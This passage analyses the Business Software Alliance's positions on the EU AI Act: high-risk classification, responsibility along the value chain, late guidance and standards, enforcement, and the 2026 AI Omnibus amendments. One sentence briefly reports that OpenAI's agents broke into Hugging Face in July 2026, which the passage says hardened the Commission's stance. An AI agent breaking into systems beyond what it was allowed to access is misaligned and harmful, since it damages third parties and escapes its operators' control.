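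Some of BSA's other requests are easier to accept. It asked the Commission to confirm that tools for drafting and distributing job advertisements are not high-risk, and that ordinary cybersecurity products are not safety components. It also wanted background checks treated more leniently because they serve security, which is less convincing because a mistaken check can lead to someone losing a job, whatever its purpose.

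The September paper is mainly about components. BSA says that under the draft, a component loses the exemption for narrow tasks once someone builds it into a larger system that influences high-risk decisions. BSA feared that a developer of harmless software would become a high-risk provider because of what another company later did with it.

The Commission has a reason to look at the whole system, because otherwise a company could split a recruitment tool into parts that extract data, score experience and sort the results, and claim the exemption for each. That reason applies to the company that assembles the parts, but it is much less persuasive for a supplier that sold one of them for general use and had no say in the rest. In that case, BSA's proposal to follow Article 25 and hold the assembler responsible seems right.

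The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. It does not appear to have published them by early December.

### Where control is shared

BSA made a related argument about the separate code on marking AI-generated content. In April 2026, it urged the drafters to exclude business-to-business and industrial uses and not to extend duties to companies that provide only the underlying model. Article 50(2) supports BSA's position on model providers, because it puts the marking duty on providers of AI systems. But a software company that licenses an image model may need the developer's help to build in a mark that is hard to remove. The exclusion for business uses has a more obvious flaw, because a marketing department can use business software to make a picture and then publish it.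 The Commission issued its own guidelines on the Article 50 duties on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

BSA bases all these filings on the principle that each company should answer for its own part, with duties that depend on the risk and on how much the company controls. This works well for the email filter and the supplier of a single component, but less well for the employer with 200 CVs, because no company has full control in that case. The model's developer knows how it trained the model, the software company knows how it built the assistant, and only the employer knows that the assistant is ranking job applicants.

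BSA would make the employer the provider, and argued in September that regulators and users are better served by one identifiable, accountable company. The employer is easy to identify, but it would have to manage risks, check data quality and carry out a conformity assessment for a product it did not build. It could test the software by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the rankings, but it could not examine the training data or correct the model. The documentation that the model's developer must provide under Article 53 goes to the software company, because it is for firms that build the model into their own systems.

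Article 25(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap. When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider must supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that no one may turn its system into a high-risk one. The contract terms that BSA wants the Commission to recognise could therefore also release the software company from helping the employer. The Commission's draft has the same weakness whenever a company excludes recruitment consistently enough. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility along the chain.

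## When the rules should apply: late guidance, missing standards and the calls for delay

Companies are still waiting for the guidelines on Article 25, as they have waited for most of the texts that explain the AI Act. BSA argues that companies cannot comply with a duty until they know what it requires, so the EU should postpone any duty it explains late, or enforce it gently at first. BSA made this argument about general-purpose models in the summer of 2025, and about high-risk systems after the Commission proposed amending the Act that November.

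### Fifteen days to find out

When the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, companies had had the final Code for 23 days, the Guidelines for 15, and the training-data template, which the Commission published on 24 July, for nine. BSA complained on 1 August that this left too little time to assess compliance. It wrote that all three texts came out in the second part of July. That is wrong for the Code, but the error hardly changes BSA's argument.

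BSA's case is strongest for the template, because it is compulsory and companies cannot complete it before it is published. The Guidelines mattered most to companies that were unsure whether they were providers, and BSA said many had no way to find out before 18 July. The engineering firm in the earlier example would have been a provider under the April draft but not under the final text, so it could have spent the spring preparing documentation it turned out not to need. The late Code did less harm because signing is voluntary, though companies still had to read it before deciding whether to sign.

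But companies had been able to read the Act since July 2024. It already listed what the documentation must contain, and the drafters had published three drafts of the Code. OpenAI can't have doubted that it was a provider. The Commission also could not fine anyone until August 2026, or until 2027 for models already on the market, as its spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed out in Euronews' *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025).

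Valembois complained of a deadline "with no grace period". This was legally correct, because the duties applied from the first day and a business customer could ask whether its supplier complied. In practice, providers of new models faced no fines for a year. That makes the complaint fairly convincing for firms that modify other companies' models, but weak for the large developers.

### Four ways to ask for more time

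Calls for "more time" covered four different requests:

- Leniency in enforcement keeps the duty and its date, but the authority goes easy on early mistakes.
- A grace period starts the duty on time but gives some companies longer to comply, usually those with products already on the market.
- A fixed delay moves the date for everyone.
- A conditional start ties the date to an event, such as the publication of standards.

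In August 2025 BSA asked the Commission for leniency, urging it to "take the limited implementation window into account" when using its enforcement powers. On 10 July it had asked the Commission to "consider options to calibrate timing" so that companies could evaluate the Code and decide whether to commit to it. That request is harder to classify. BSA may have had in mind the end of 2025, which member states and the Commission were then discussing as a date for implementing the Code. BSA did not ask the EU to postpone the Act in either statement.

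On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The list of signatories in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* includes Airbus, ASML and the French model developer Mistral, but not BSA. BSA also didn't mention the letter in its two statements that summer, so there is no sign that it endorsed the request. This doesn't prove that BSA disagreed, since the signatories wrote as representatives of European companies and BSA's best-known members are American. But a few associations signed too, and BSA's own requests were much more modest.

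The Commission refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", Regnier told reporters, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Polish government had raised a possible pause in June, and the Czech government had asked for a delay of at least two years. More than 50 organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, warned the Commission on 9 July that a delay would undermine accountability. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who later criticised the final Code, thought a delay was acceptable but feared that the Act would lose momentum if the delay was long.

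For general-purpose models, the Commission kept to its refusal. For high-risk systems, it proposed a delay four and a half months later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their availability, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. The Office now expected providers to have used that time to prepare.

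More than 30 providers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology site. Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others were about copyright and transparency, and these went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training-data summary.

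Model providers in effect got the leniency BSA had asked for, although legislators had written the year without fines into the Act long before BSA's statement. The first requests came 13 months after companies received the Guidelines, so the short notice of July 2025 was no longer much of an excuse.

The Commission's tone hardened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In September, Regnier said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December.

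### The standards that did not arrive

For high-risk systems, BSA's timing argument rests mainly on harmonised standards. The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a company that sells recruitment software must train it on "sufficiently representative" data and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard would give the company a way to check both, and a presumption of conformity if it followed the standard. Without one, the company can still comply by designing its own tests and defending them if an authority asks, but it may have to repeat the work if a later standard requires different tests.

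The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to Marcelin. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026, they published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development.

The first deadline was probably unrealistic. It gave the committees 23 months, and they began before the legislators had agreed on the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that European standards take six years on average, which the Commission hopes to cut to four. At the average pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in 2029. In late November, the European Ombudsman also called for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work (*Commission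 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### From proposal to law

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, which would make the start of the high-risk duties depend on whether standards and other compliance tools were available. Once the Commission decided that they were, companies would have six more months for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment software, and twelve for the regulated products in Annex I. If no decision came in time, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

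BSA's *Digital Omnibus Moves EU Digital Regulation in the Right Direction* (2025), published the same day, "particularly" welcomed the link to standards. The link was weaker than this praise suggests, because under the Commission's proposal the rules would start to apply by the final dates even if the standards were still missing. The rules could start earlier if the standards were finished.

In its position paper of 28 January, BSA (2026) supported much of the proposal and recommended improvements to the transitional periods. AFME's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) was more direct about dates, asking for a fixed delay to December 2027, separated from the rest of the package if necessary. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) called for a pause that would also relieve the time pressure on legislators. The EU's data protection authorities, however,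 cautioned against making core protections depend too heavily on when standards appear, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

Parliament and the member states both replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. They chose the latest dates the Commission's proposal allowed, so companies had little to complain about on timing. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reported that Parliament's committees voted for fixed dates on 18 March, by 101 to 9 with 8 abstentions, because they thought the Commission's mechanism too uncertain. BSA's *EU AI Simplification Risks Missing the Mark* (2026), issued the same day, warned about other changes. BSA feared that the legislators were weakening the Commission's simplifications and adding "blanket requirements", which it did not name.

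The text then went to trilogues, closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council (representing the member states) and the Commission agree on a common version of a law. In its recommendations of 7 April, BSA (2026) asked the negotiators for "clear compliance timelines" and no longer stressed the link to standards. It also opposed additions that would expand obligations along the AI value chain.

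A round of talks failed at the end of April over AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Until then, a company that stopped preparing for the high-risk duties due in August risked being unready for them. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

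| Subject | What BSA wanted | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | A link to standards; later, clear timelines | Six months after compliance tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | The same | Twelve months after compliance tools are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
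| Marking of AI output by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Better transitional periods | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | Alignment with sectoral laws | No change to the Machinery Regulation | Equivalent rules under the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring of high-risk systems after sale | More flexibility | No compulsory template | Voluntary template by 2 September 2027 |
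| Codes of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary codes | No power to give a code general validity | As proposed |
| Sensitive personal data for correcting bias | Wider permission | Wider permission | Wider permission, where strictly necessary |
| Registration of systems exempt from high-risk status | The Commission's simplifications kept | Abolished | Kept, with a shorter form |
| AI literacy of staff | The Commission's simplifications kept | Task for governments and the Commission | Softer duty for companies |

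### Why BSA counted only two simplifications

On the day of the deal, Valembois named only two "true" simplifications in BSA's *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission's Ambition* (2026): the "grace period" before the high-risk rules apply (he seems to have meant the postponement) and the exemption for machinery. He said the negotiators had diluted or reversed many of the others.

The last two rows of the table show what he may have meant. The Commission wanted to end the registration of systems that Article 6(3) exempts from high-risk status. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, had lobbied for this and for replacing the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The legislators kept both duties in a milder form. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they called registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.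 Companies must now "take measures to support" AI literacy, whereas the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.

The legislators also added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators that could foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The final text published by the Council of the EU (2026) also lets authorities fine a company that withholds the help it owes under Article 25 to a customer who has become the provider, which gives sellers of general software more reason to provide that help.

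The machinery exemption spares manufacturers overlapping procedures, but they still have to make their machines' AI safe. The maker of an industrial robot with AI safety functions will mostly follow the Machinery Regulation rather than both it and the AI Act, and the Commission must add requirements to that regulation that give the same level of protection. Few of BSA's members are likely to benefit, because they mostly sell software. The legislators went further than the Commission on this point, since the Commission's proposal left the Machinery Regulation alone.

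BSA's count of two leaves out several measures it had supported. In November it welcomed wider permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias, and the final law grants this under strict conditions. In January it endorsed more flexible monitoring after sale and voluntary codes of practice, and it got both. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity, and the legislators confirmed that providers may rely on a code once the AI Office and the AI Board have assessed it as adequate. BSA may regard these measures as clarifications, but they spare companies work or uncertainty at least as clearly as a postponement does.

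### Lost protection and unsolved problems

The consumer group BEUC (2026) opposed the delay during the trilogues and asked that any delay at least be unconditional and non-renewable. Data protection and discrimination law still apply during the 16-month delay, and enforcement of the high-risk rules in that time would probably have been patchy without standards or fully working national authorities. But a job applicant whom software ranks in early 2027 will not have the protection of those rules, which would have applied from August 2026, even though the applicant did nothing to cause the delay.

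BEUC also opposed the longer grace period for systems already on the market, which could matter more than the 16-month delay. If a company sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling it to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030, but private employers have no final date. The grace period rewards companies for launching before the deadline and not changing the design afterwards. Software companies update their products often, so its effect will depend heavily on which updates count as significant.

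In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the high-risk rules excessive, as BSA often does, but calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. This is also a fair criticism of BSA's count, because postponing a duty doesn't make it simpler unless the EU uses the extra months to finish the standards and guidelines. The legislators asked the Commission to have them ready "in due time", but the new dates apply even if they are not.

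### The Digital Fitness Check

BSA now hopes to get its remaining changes through the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of how well EU digital laws work together. In May, Valembois asked the Commission to use it to bring "clarity and proportionality" to these laws. BSA's January paper makes more specific requests that would suit the review, including better alignment between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, and the capability-based approach to general-purpose models. The Commission opened a public consultation for the review on the day it proposed the Omnibus and closed it on 11 March 2026. It does not appear to have proposed any legislation as a result by early December.
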